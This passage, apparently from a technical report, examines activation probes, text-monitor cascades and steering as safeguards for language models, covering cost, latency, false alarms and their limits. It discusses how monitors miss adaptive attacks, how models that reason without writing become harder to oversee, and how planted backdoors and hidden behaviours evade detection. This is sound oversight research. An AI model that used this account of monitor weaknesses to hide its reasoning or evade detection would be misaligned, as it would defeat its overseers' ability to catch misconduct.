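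McKenzie and colleagues instead tried to detect high-stakes interactions, in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Many of these involve no malice, such as a patient asking for medical advice. The researchers trained probes on layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six outside datasets that included medical records, conversations about mental health and requests to use software tools. They compared the probes with Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, some prompted to judge the stakes and others fine-tuned to do so.

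The probes reached an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the computation. But a monitor with a good AUROC can still be a poor trigger. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best text monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither would be adequate as the only safeguard if a false alarm directly affected a user.

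The probes improved considerably when the researchers added examples from the setting where the probes would be used. As few as 32 examples helped, and with more, the probes outperformed the best prompted monitor, Llama 3.3 70B itself. But the researchers didn't give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so the experiment doesn't show which method gains more from them. GPT-4o labelled the test cases, and the researchers discarded the ambiguous ones. Real traffic would include ambiguous cases, so both kinds of monitor would probably do worse on it.

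### Constitutional Classifiers++

The most thoroughly tested combination of the two methods is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in January 2026. It guards against users who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It is named after its "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content from which Anthropic generates the training data.

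Anthropic's previous system had one text classifier that read only prompts and another that read only replies. A reply can look harmless without its prompt, so the researchers replaced both with an exchange classifier, which reads each reply, as the model writes it, together with the prompt. This let fewer attacks through but needed 50% more computation. They then added a smaller text classifier to screen all exchanges and pass about 10% to the exchange classifier. This first stage used about 77% of the two-stage system's computation, so it was the obvious part to replace with a probe.

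In the final design, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe cannot refuse anything by itself, but its score still counts in the final decision.

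Anthropic ran the system on real traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which a safeguard scores queries without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of queries, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. Refusing every query the probe escalated would have produced about 110 times as many refusals. Mistaken refusals would have made up at most 0.05% of queries, and presumably less, since some of the refused queries were probably real attempts at misuse.

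To test robustness, Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 for a single method that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed in useful content as an unprotected model's. The table compares the four systems, with computation measured relative to the older pair of classifiers.

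| System | Computation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cascade with the probe needed about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade of two text classifiers. Part of the 40-fold saving comes not from the probe but from a newer text classifier and a more efficient pipeline, which had already cut the computation needed to read an exchange by a factor of three. Most of the rest comes from running the text classifier on only one exchange in eighteen.

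The evidence that the new system is also more robust is weaker than it appears from the table. The testers' single success against it took 30 hours. At the rate for the cascade of two text classifiers, the 198,000 attempts against the new system would have turned up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. Even at the oldest system's rate, which would have given 3.7, the chance of finding one or none would be roughly 12% if each attempt were independent. The rounds of testing also differed in the model under protection, some of the questions and the payment scheme. A cautious reading is that adding the probe let the safeguard run on far less compute without making it noticeably easier to defeat, and that the new system refused slightly more queries than the cascade it replaced.

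### Why the combination did better than either alone

The researchers tested this more cleanly on about 7,000 recorded attacks, with every detector set to flag the same share of ordinary conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, nearly matching the Haiku 4.5 classifier and beating a text classifier a third of Haiku's size. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier gave the best result by a wide margin. Averaging the scores of the two text classifiers helped only a little, although running both takes much more compute.

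Averaging helps when two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose a score above 0 means harmful. A harmless chemistry question gets 1 from the probe and −3 from the text classifier, while a real attack gets 3 from the probe and −1 from the text classifier. On its own, the probe would flag both and the text classifier would flag neither. With Anthropic's weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier, the question scores 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.8 and the attack scores 1.65 − 0.45 = 1.2, so the combination gets both right. If the two detectors had ranked the cases the same way, averaging would have added nothing.

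Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared how the detectors ranked the recorded attacks. The two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other more than the probe's ranking agreed with the Haiku classifier's. All the detectors were trained on the same data, so the difference probably comes from what they read. The probe reads the guarded model's activations, which may capture meaning that a small text classifier misses, although it can only apply a linear rule to them, and it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test why the rankings differed.

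McKenzie and colleagues found the same pattern with different models and a different target. Adding a fine-tuned text monitor with only 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone, even though the monitor was weaker than the probe. The exception was their strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. A cascade came close to that monitor's accuracy with much less compute but did not exceed it.

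### What a cascade can and can't gain

If the cheap detector has a cost of C₁ per case, the expensive one has a cost of C₂, and a fraction f of cases goes to the expensive one, the average cost is

C = C₁ + f · C₂

If a probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the guarded model and escalates 5% of cases to a second reader as large as the guarded model, the two together use 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the guarded model's compute. The second reader accounts for almost all of that, so reducing the probe's compute further would save little. A more accurate probe would save more, because the developer could escalate fewer cases. In the 2025 study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this approach to cut compute by more than a factor of ten, with little loss of accuracy.

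The simplest kind of cascade treats anything that the first stage doesn't escalate as harmless, so its true positive rate can't exceed the first stage's. If the probe escalates 95% of attacks and the text monitor flags 90% of those, the system catches 85.5%. But it raises a false alarm only when both stages are wrong. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues sometimes found that a cascade did slightly better than its stronger stage alone, because the weaker stage had screened out more false alarms than real attacks. They warn that this may not hold against attackers who focus on the first stage, and none of the testers in their study had set out to attack the probes.

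McKenzie and colleagues sent the second reader the cases near the middle of the probe's scores, where the probe was least certain, rather than the highest-scoring ones. They averaged the two monitors' scores for those cases. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters then needed to read only 40% of cases to match the accuracy it had when reading all of them. This works well for sorting cases by importance, but it could be wasteful as a safeguard against rare attacks. If most traffic is harmless, the cases near the middle of the probe's scores would be harmless too.

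### Probes on Gemini

In Google DeepMind's study of cyberattack requests, also from January 2026, Kramár and colleagues compared probes with much larger text monitors. The monitors were Gemini models given the user's prompt and instructions for judging it. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model under protection, so using it on every request could roughly double the cost of the service. The table shows the error rates of those monitors and of the windowed attention probe that the researchers chose for further work.

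| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 25.5% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 6.1% | 13.4% | 55.4% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 27.4% | 26.3% |
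| Weighted error | 2.04% | 2.21% | 3.71% | 2.64% |

The weighted error covers these and several other tests, and counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. On this measure the probe was a little worse than Flash and Pro and clearly better than Flash-Lite, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a language model. Compared with Flash, it did as well on short attacks and raised fewer false alarms on harmless questions about security, but it missed about twice as many of the attacks that developed over several turns. It also flagged more than twice as many ordinary requests (0.7% against 0.3%), which matters a lot when nearly all traffic is harmless.

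The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers chose the probe's threshold to suit the weighted error, whereas the prompted models only answered yes or no. Pro missed more attacks than Flash but raised fewer false alarms, and a threshold might have let the researchers trade one for the other. They did try eight other prompts, but found no significant improvement.

The older probe designs failed on long inputs, but Flash-Lite also missed more than half of the long attacks, so a monitor can fail on long inputs even when it reads the text itself. The Flash and Pro monitors, however, handled long prompts fairly well without special preparation, whereas the researchers had to redesign their probe or pay far more to train it on long examples. In general, a large language model is more likely than a probe to handle inputs its developer didn't anticipate.

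The best results again came from a cascade, which uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a language model. With Flash as the language model, error was lowest when about 8% of cases were sent to it, and the cascade was then more accurate than Flash alone. Sending more cases made the results worse, presumably because Flash then overrode the probe on cases where the probe was more reliable. A cascade costing about one-fiftieth as much as Flash alone was already slightly more accurate. However, the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much more certain than the gain in accuracy.

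Kramár and colleagues state that their probing techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which attackers adjust to the defence. Google has nonetheless deployed probes of this kind in its public Gemini products, where they add an obstacle to misuse that takes little compute.

All four studies concern what users ask for, and none tests a model that is working against its overseers. Their detectors flag, escalate or block, but don't edit activations. The studies therefore support using activations as a trigger, but don't show whether steering would work after the trigger fires. OpenAI has applied a similar layered design to its own models' conduct inside the company, with activation probes first and a language model next, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

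### Checking an alarm

When a text monitor flags an agent, a person can find the passage in the transcript and decide whether the monitor was right, and a colleague can read the same passage and disagree. The transcript is also evidence that people outside the company can understand, for example in a dispute with a customer or an inquiry after an accident. The monitor can give reasons for its verdict too, but these may not be what caused it, and the reviewer still has to check them against the transcript.

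A probe's alarm is a number, so the reviewer usually has to read the text to interpret it. This works when the text shows the problem, but when the text looks innocent, the reviewer can't easily tell whether the probe made a mistake or detected something that doesn't show in the text. A probe would be most valuable in these cases, so a developer who dismisses every alarm that the text doesn't support loses much of the benefit of having one.

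Reviewers can check a probe's scores to some extent. McKenzie and colleagues' probe gave a high-stakes score to a message from a user who had gone through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery and wondered whether this was very wrong. When the researchers removed the word "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes. They could also display which words had contributed most, because an attention probe assigns each token a score and a weight. This display helps reviewers find crude mistakes like that one. It would help less with a probe for deception, because a reviewer who saw high scores on a few ordinary words would still not know what the model had been computing at that point.

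The written record is most useful when it includes the model's reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI systems that think in human language offer an unusual opportunity, because overseers can look for the intent to misbehave before the model acts on it. An action alone often leaves the intent unclear. An agent that switches off a log may be saving disk space or hiding its tracks, and reasoning that mentions the auditors would make the intent clear in a way that no probe score could. The researchers also call this opportunity fragile and acknowledge that overseers will miss some misbehaviour.

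### As models write less of their reasoning

A language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do between one token and the next. When a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back, so the chain of thought shows some of the work on hard problems. A model that can do more steps within its layers needs to write down less, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought gets less information.

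In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning looks like. They found that models reason better without writing when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Later training by reinforcement learning, or on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for how easily someone could monitor a model, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as developers scale them up.

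This is a problem because better text prediction is one of developers' main aims. In the post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish how their models' unwritten reasoning changes as prediction improves. OpenAI has already done so. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it acknowledges a decrease in the model's monitorability and treats the model's own alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

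The decline in visible reasoning affects some kinds of text monitoring more than others. A classifier that looks for weapons instructions in a reply works just as well if the model stops showing its reasoning, because the harm is in the reply. Monitors can also still check an agent's commands, file edits and network traffic, since the agent can't do its work without them. They mainly lose evidence of intent, which matters far more when the threat is an adversarial model than when it is a malicious user. With less of that evidence, an output monitor may be unable to flag a model until it does something plainly wrong.

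Activations exist whether or not the model writes anything, so probes become more attractive as written reasoning declines. But that isn't enough to make them a replacement for reading outputs. Unwritten reasoning about a plan to deceive must pass through the activations in some form, and a probe can detect it only if it was trained to recognise that form. None of the four studies tried to detect such reasoning, and the new models that reason silently may represent their plans differently from the models used to test probes so far.

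### Who can look inside

A text monitor can read the output of almost any model, including another company's. A probe needs the model's activations, so its user normally has to run the model's weights or rely on the developer to do it. McKenzie and colleagues could work with Llama because its weights are public. Only the companies that host Claude and Gemini can install probes on them.

As with GAVEL, each new model requires training and testing a new probe. A text monitor can usually stay in place, although its accuracy may change if the new model writes differently.

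*Rogue AI agents* says that those who depend on closed models face a structural asymmetry. A hospital that uses such a model through an online service can read its replies and log its actions, but cannot check what the model represented internally. Outside investigators, like those who examined the break-in at Hugging Face, face much the same limits unless the developer cooperates. If models put less of their reasoning into words, these outsiders lose the most, because they can't read activations instead.

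## What do delay and false alarms cost?

A trigger adds computation to every request, including harmless ones, and may delay the response. False alarms also leave some innocent users with a worse answer or none. The false positive rates below come from detectors of malicious requests.

### Counting operations

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results, which takes about two operations per number. If it reads all L layers of a model whose activations have d numbers each, it needs

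2 × L × d operations per token

Cunningham and colleagues' paper on Constitutional Classifiers++ puts this at about 377,000 operations for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, based on 46 layers and a width of 4,096. But the model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, according to both Ji (2025), *Gemma explained*, and a configuration file quoted on Hugging Face, so the correct count is 2 × 62 × 5,376 = 666,624. The paper may have confused the model with the older Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers according to a copy of its configuration on Hugging Face.

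A separate classifier needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. That is 12,000 times as many as the probe needs, rather than 21,000 times, but the error doesn't change the argument. A probe that reads only one layer of Gemma 3 27B needs even fewer operations, under 11,000 per token.

### Why so little arithmetic can still cause delay

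Operation counts are a poor guide to delay, because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data or instructions. Servers reduce the wait by recording the series of small programs that the chip runs for one token, called a CUDA graph, and replaying it for later tokens. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) found that replay saved 3.05 milliseconds per token, about a fifth of the total.

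Researchers usually attach probes with hooks, which are pieces of Python code that run when the model reaches a given layer. Python doesn't run during replay, so a developer who wants to use hooks would have to give up replay. Each token in that test would then take about 26% longer, even if the probe did very little arithmetic.

The alternative is to build the probe into the recording, which is difficult. The first version described in *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) cut a server's throughput by 52.8%. The developers then tried running the probe on one call in 64. The slowdown disappeared, but the probe never ran, because the server checked whether to include it only while making the recording and left it out. A speed test alone would have missed this failure. The developers eventually fixed the slowdown by merging several dozen small operations into one.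 These probes measured the model's attention memory, not harm, but a harm probe would have to fit into the same recording.

Copying activations off the chip also adds delay. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that copy the activations from every layer while vLLM, a widely used open serving system, answers requests. One existing plug-in raised the median wait for the first token from 12–34 milliseconds to 152–252 milliseconds, because the model had to pause for each copy. The paper's own system copies in the background and slowed online serving by about 6% on average. A trigger should need much less copying, because a probe that runs on the chip has to send out only one number per token, whereas Llama 3.1 8B produces about 131,000 across its layers. Background copying also works better for monitors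 that raise alarms after the fact than for interventions, which have to wait for the score.

Some published overhead figures for probes would look worse on a fast server. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a tool from the startup Wrynx that runs probes during generation and can stop a request. The small model GPT-2 took about 47 milliseconds per token on a laptop processor, and eight small neural-network probes added 1.28 milliseconds, or 2.7%. Yu and colleagues measured about 7 milliseconds per token for Llama 3.1 8B on a server, and 1.28 milliseconds would be 18% of that. Khatri makes no claim about the overhead on graphics chips.

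Steering has its own overhead. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) built steering into vLLM and tested it on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For batches of short answers, steering one layer reduced throughput by 10% and steering all 28 layers reduced it by 12%, so most of the slowdown came from intercepting the computation at all. For longer answers, the reductions were 4% and 6.5%. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers a model that reads images, reports an increase from 839 to 847 milliseconds for ten questions. This is smaller than the variation between runs, but the sparse autoencoder also took up half a gigabyte of memory. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) found negligible overhead for vectors fixed in advance, but its own method calculates a new adjustment for each token, which slows every token.

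### Which token the intervention can still change

A model computes its layers in order, so for any given token, a probe can trigger steering only at layers after the last one it reads. In a model with 32 layers, a probe at layer 10 can trigger steering at layer 15 for the same token. A probe that reads layer 32, or every layer, produces its score only after all the layers have finished, so steering can start only at the next token. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes that read every layer let the fewest attacks through, so a developer who wants to steer may have to give up some accuracy to act sooner.

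Blocking text leaves more time than steering does, because the server can discard a token that the model has already chosen but the user hasn't seen. But the server must still be able to stop promptly. According to Khatri, vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests. At least one more token therefore follows the one that set off the trigger, and under heavy load a few may.

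The server could instead wait for the probe's result before continuing. In vLLM, this delays every request in the batch, including those the probe isn't checking. Khatri's tool lets the developer set a time limit and choose what happens when the probe exceeds it. A slow probe then causes missed attacks if the text goes through, or false alarms if the request stops. When Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe in the background, it missed about half the activations if the model didn't wait for it, and cut throughput by 53% if the model did.

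Smoothing adds a delay that faster hardware can't remove. Take the exponential moving average described earlier, with a weight of α on each new score. If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the average after n tokens is

E_n = 1 − (1 − α)^n

With α = 0.5, the average goes 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375, so a trigger with a threshold of 0.9 fires on the fourth token. With α = 0.1, it fires on the 22nd. The slower average filters out brief spikes better, but it would also miss a harmful passage of 20 tokens.

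Three extra tokens of a long weapons recipe are of little use, but a command that deletes a folder may be only a few tokens long. The system can therefore hold back the latest tokens until the average probe score has had time to respond to them. At 7 milliseconds per token, a four-token buffer delays the text by 28 milliseconds, which a reader wouldn't notice. An agent's commands are even easier to handle, since the system can hold each one until the probe has scored all of it.

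### When harm is rare

Delay affects everyone a little, whereas a false alarm can cost one person the whole answer. How many false alarms there are for each real one depends mostly on how rare harm is. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose that 10 exchanges in a million are harmful, and that the trigger catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 0.05%, roughly the share of queries that Anthropic's production system would have refused. It raises 9 true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

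Catching every harmful exchange would add only one true alarm. To make half the alarms true, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of 55, to about 0.0009%. The rate of harmful exchanges from an adversarial model is unknown and could be much lower. If a model tried to sabotage its work in one exchange out of ten million, the trigger at its current false positive rate would raise about 5,000 false alarms for every attempt.

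An average false-alarm rate also doesn't show which users get the false alarms. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on harmless multi-turn conversations about security, written to resemble the build-up to an attack. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 1% of ordinary short requests but 75% of these conversations. The probe that the researchers selected flagged 11% of them. Both figures are rough because, judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only about 61 conversations. Still, someone who teaches network security could get far more false alarms than the average user.

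### How errors add up over a long text

The earlier example of a trigger that takes the maximum over tokens follows a general formula. If each harmless token has a probability q of setting the trigger off, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm somewhere in n tokens is

1 − (1 − q)^n

At the rate in that example, 1 in 100,000 tokens, a reply of 2,000 tokens has about a 2% chance of a false alarm. Reducing that chance to 0.05% would require a rate of 1 in 4 million tokens.

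In practice, errors on nearby tokens are correlated. A harmless passage about chemistry may produce 50 high scores in a row, but the first one stops the reply. If false alarms always came in runs of 50, a rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens would mean one run in 5 million tokens, and the chance of a false alarm in a 2,000-token reply would be 0.04%.

The Gemini results fall between these extremes. The moving-average probe's false positive rate was 1.0% on short coding requests and 13.6% on the harmless prompts of about 900,000 tokens. If errors had been independent, the rate on the long prompts would have been about 60%, even assuming the short requests were 10,000 tokens long. The rate per token is therefore a poor predictor of false alarms, and developers need to measure them on whole conversations of realistic length.

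False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because agents take many steps. If a trigger has a 0.05% chance of wrongly stopping an agent at each step, and the errors are independent, a 1,000-step task has a 39% chance of being interrupted. The user might lose a day's work, or the agent might leave a database half changed.

### What a false alarm costs

An escalation only adds computation and perhaps a short pause for the user. Checking a 2,000-token exchange with a 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 16 trillion operations, compared with roughly 108 trillion for a 27-billion-parameter model to process it originally.

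A user who is refused an answer knows it and can rephrase the question, complain or go elsewhere. The developer learns from complaints that something is wrong with the trigger. The harm depends on who is asking. A refusal is a nuisance to a student but might be dangerous for someone asking which household chemicals they have just inhaled.

As the dispute over Fable 5 showed, users can't complain about steering they don't know about. The developer may not notice the damage either, because the request is logged as completed normally. Suppose steering lowers a model's accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 14%, as one method did in the experiments described below, and the trigger wrongly fires on 1% of such problems. Average accuracy across all the problems then falls by only 0.6 percentage points, which a developer could easily take for noise.

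Replacing CAST's on-off gate with a graded one like that of DSAS, which *GAPS* also tested, can limit the damage. If the probe gives a harmless prompt a score of 0.55, an on-off gate with a threshold of 0.5 would steer it at full strength, and a graded gate at 55%. But the graded gate would also steer a prompt that scores 0.2 at 20% strength, where the on-off gate would leave it alone. A graded gate therefore does less harm in borderline cases but applies a small amount of steering to much of the traffic.

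### Measured damage from steering

The 14% comes from *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, May 2026), which examines why steering makes models worse at unrelated tasks. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary reasoning and instruction-following tasks while steering it towards behaviours such as seeking power or giving truthful answers. This comes close to measuring the effect of a false alarm, because the steering is on while the user wants something unrelated.

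| Method | Power-seeking (1 to 4) | Maths problems | Science questions | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 | 75.2% | 66.3% | 26.2% |
| Constant vector in the residual stream | 2.49 | 14.0% | 25.0% | 14.5% |
| CAST | 2.04 | 41.8% | 40.5% | 18.2% |
| Constant vector in the attention queries | 2.55 | 22.5% | 34.2% | 11.5% |
| The same, with key-orthogonal projection | 2.51 | 66.6% | 65.0% | 25.0% |

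The test scores are averages over all the behaviours. The researchers chose the steering strength that worked best for each behaviour, without considering side effects, so a more cautious developer would probably see less damage. A light form of retraining also caused damage, reducing the maths score to 29.0%.

CAST's results are inconsistent across studies. Models using it solved no maths problems in Sheng and colleagues' comparison, but lost little general knowledge in the GAPS study. Each result comes from a team that was promoting a different method or an improvement on CAST, and each team used its own set-up, so a developer can't rely on any of them as an estimate for a new model.

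Luo and colleagues trace much of the damage in the attention queries to what they call attention rerouting. To decide how much each earlier token matters, part of the model compares a list of numbers for the current token, the query q, with a list for each earlier token, the key k. The score for token j is

s_j = q · k_j / √d′

where d′ is the length of the lists. Each token's share of the attention is proportional to e^(s_j). Adding a steering vector λr to the query changes the score by λ(r · k_j) / √d′. If every score rises by the same amount, the shares stay the same. Steering disturbs attention only when it raises some scores more than others.

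Suppose one token, the price in a maths problem, has an attention score of 3 and ten unimportant tokens each have a score of 0. The price gets 67% of the attention. If steering adds 2 to the score of each unimportant token and nothing to that of the price, the price's share falls to 21%. When asked about a pizza whose price was in the question, the steered model answered that "the cost of the pizza is not provided", which is the kind of mistake this shift would produce.

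The obvious remedy would be to remove every part of the steering vector that changes relative scores, but this also removed most of the steering. The researchers instead compared the keys of the few tokens that get most of the attention with the keys of the rest, and found the directions U along which they differ most. They then removed only those directions from the vector:

r̃ = r − UUᵀr

If the important and unimportant tokens differed only in the first number of their keys, the correction would change a steering vector of (2, 1, 3) to (0, 1, 3). The corrected vector can still shift attention among the important tokens. The researchers applied the correction to the 20% of attention heads (the parallel units that compute attention) where the original vector disturbed attention most. The maths score recovered from 22.5% to 66.6%, with little loss of steering.

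Damage increased with the length of the text. In another test, the model had to find a fact hidden in a long document while the steering made it put its answers in quotation marks. With 16,000 tokens of text, the unsteered model found the fact 97.8% of the time. Steering the queries reduced this to 72.6%, or to 88.2% with the correction. The same steering barely lowered accuracy at 1,000 tokens. A test on short texts could therefore miss damage that would matter to an agent working through long files.

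The explanation covers steering in the attention queries, whereas CAST and most other rules in this field change the residual stream. That change alters the queries, the keys and everything else the layer computes, so the correction doesn't transfer directly. The researchers were also trying to add behaviours, and their model was not adversarial.

Developers can also reduce damage by steering fewer tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, gave several methods the same budget, meaning the share of tokens they could steer, and compared the results. Their main method steers token t with probability

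p_t = p_0 + a e_t + b ē_t

kept between 0 and 1. Here e_t is how far the current activation falls short of a target for the wanted behaviour, and ē_t is a moving average of recent shortfalls. With p_0 = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, a steady shortfall of 1 brings the probability to 0.5. A single shortfall after a run of zeros gives only 0.34 if the average puts a weight of 0.2 on the newest value. The method therefore responds more to a lasting drift than to one odd token.

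Among the methods with a budget, this one and a simpler one that steers the tokens furthest from the wanted behaviour changed behaviour the most for a given budget and harmed fluency the least. They are useful for adjusting tone or reducing toxic language. They are less well suited to guarding against rare, serious harm, because the random choice could miss the one token that matters and a fixed budget doesn't depend on how often harm occurs.

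### Choosing the threshold

A trigger should fire when the expected harm it prevents is greater than the expected cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given its score. Let M be the cost of a harmful exchange that goes ahead, F the cost of a false alarm, and e the probability that the action works. The trigger should fire when

p × e × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + eM)

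Here we set M at 10,000 and assume for now that the action always works. This value and the other costs in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Act when the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate to another classifier | 1 | 0.01% |
| Refuse to answer | 100 | 1% |
| Stop an agent in the middle of a long task | 1,000 | 9% |

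A developer can therefore use one probe with several thresholds, escalating at a low score and stopping the model only at a high one. The formula also gives a higher threshold for actions that seldom work. If a response causes a loss of 100 when it is a mistake and succeeds only 2% of the time, as steering did in the shutdown experiment, it is worth using only when the probability of harm is above 33%. F is hardest to estimate for silent steering, because it includes damage that nobody has noticed.

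The probe's output has to be corrected for how rare harmful exchanges are before it can be used as p in this formula. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives probabilities suited to traffic in which half of all exchanges are harmful. Suppose its output is 0.999, or odds of 999 to 1. If only 10 real exchanges in a million are harmful, the correction divides those odds by about 100,000, which leaves a probability of about 1%. This calculation holds only if real traffic otherwise resembles the training data.

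Developers usually compare two thresholds by counting errors. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, 10 of them harmful, if a lower threshold raised detection from 90% to 97% and the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.5%, it would on average catch 0.7 more harmful exchanges and raise 4,500 more false alarms, or about 6,400 for each additional catch. The lower threshold could be a good choice if an alarm leads to escalation and the harm is a biological weapon, but it would be a very bad choice if an alarm leads to refusal and the harm is a rude joke.

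Kramár and colleagues weight the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. By the same arithmetic, if 10 requests in a million are attacks, one missed attack counts as much as about 10,000 false alarms. If 1,000 in a million are attacks, it counts as much as only about 100. A developer who copies the weights without knowing the base rate doesn't know how many false alarms they are treating as equal to one missed attack. In the full version of the formula, false alarms on harmless security questions count only a twenty-fifth as much as those on ordinary requests. The researchers consider occasional mistakes on such questions acceptable, but those mistakes affect the people who ask them.

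For an adversarial model, the developer knows neither the base rate nor the true positive rate, so the formula can't give a threshold. The false positive rate is easier to measure if the model behaves well in nearly all ordinary traffic. The developer can then choose a threshold based on how many false alarms the company can handle. If people can review 50 alarms a day out of a million exchanges, the false positive rate can't be higher than 0.005%. A threshold chosen this way limits the number of false alarms, but the share of real misconduct it would catch remains unknown.

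## Could a capable model misbehave without setting off the trigger?

That share could be low for reasons that no choice of threshold would fix. A rule that steers a model away from misbehaviour rests on four assumptions:

1. The feature is present whenever the model misbehaves.
2. The misbehaviour depends on the feature.
3. The model has no other route to the same result.
4. The rest of the model does not compensate when the rule suppresses the feature.

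A rule that stops the model only needs the feature to fire in time, because a halted model can't produce the behaviour another way or compensate for the intervention. Steering needs all four assumptions to hold. Researchers have tested each of them to some extent, mostly on ordinary models recalling facts or answering questions. Those results show how language models compute, but they don't show what an adversarial model would do.

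### Is the feature always present?

Nobody has settled whether bad intent has a common internal signal. The evidence is more encouraging for misbehaviour that comes from extra training. Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) found that fine-tuning reuses neurons whose functions the model acquired in its initial training. If misbehaviour learned in fine-tuning also draws on existing features, a detector built before fine-tuning has some chance of recognising it.

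According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), their study included an audit of 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviours, such as believing planted falsehoods or exploiting flaws in a reward. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 audit each model three times with each of three sets of tools. It was right 40% of the time when it could only read outputs, 61% when it could also push the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had neuron readings as well. One model would talk about Israeli food only if the year was 2027. No prompt in the audit mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings found it all three times.

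The task would be harder for a live trigger. Shone and Dunlap's method compares each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, but a model that acquired bad aims during its main training would have no clean original to compare with. The auditor also got a quarter of the cases wrong even though it could take its time, which a live trigger could not.

### Does the behaviour depend on the feature?

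A probe can respond to something that accompanies misbehaviour but doesn't cause it, in which case removing that thing won't stop the misbehaviour.

In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same questions as Anthropic's near-perfect sleeper agent probes, then steered along it to try to switch off planted backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. This worked no better than steering in random directions. A direction built from the cue that sets off the backdoor worked better, but somebody who downloads a model wouldn't know the cue. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. The study didn't test Anthropic's original sleeper agents, so it doesn't show that steering would have failed on those.

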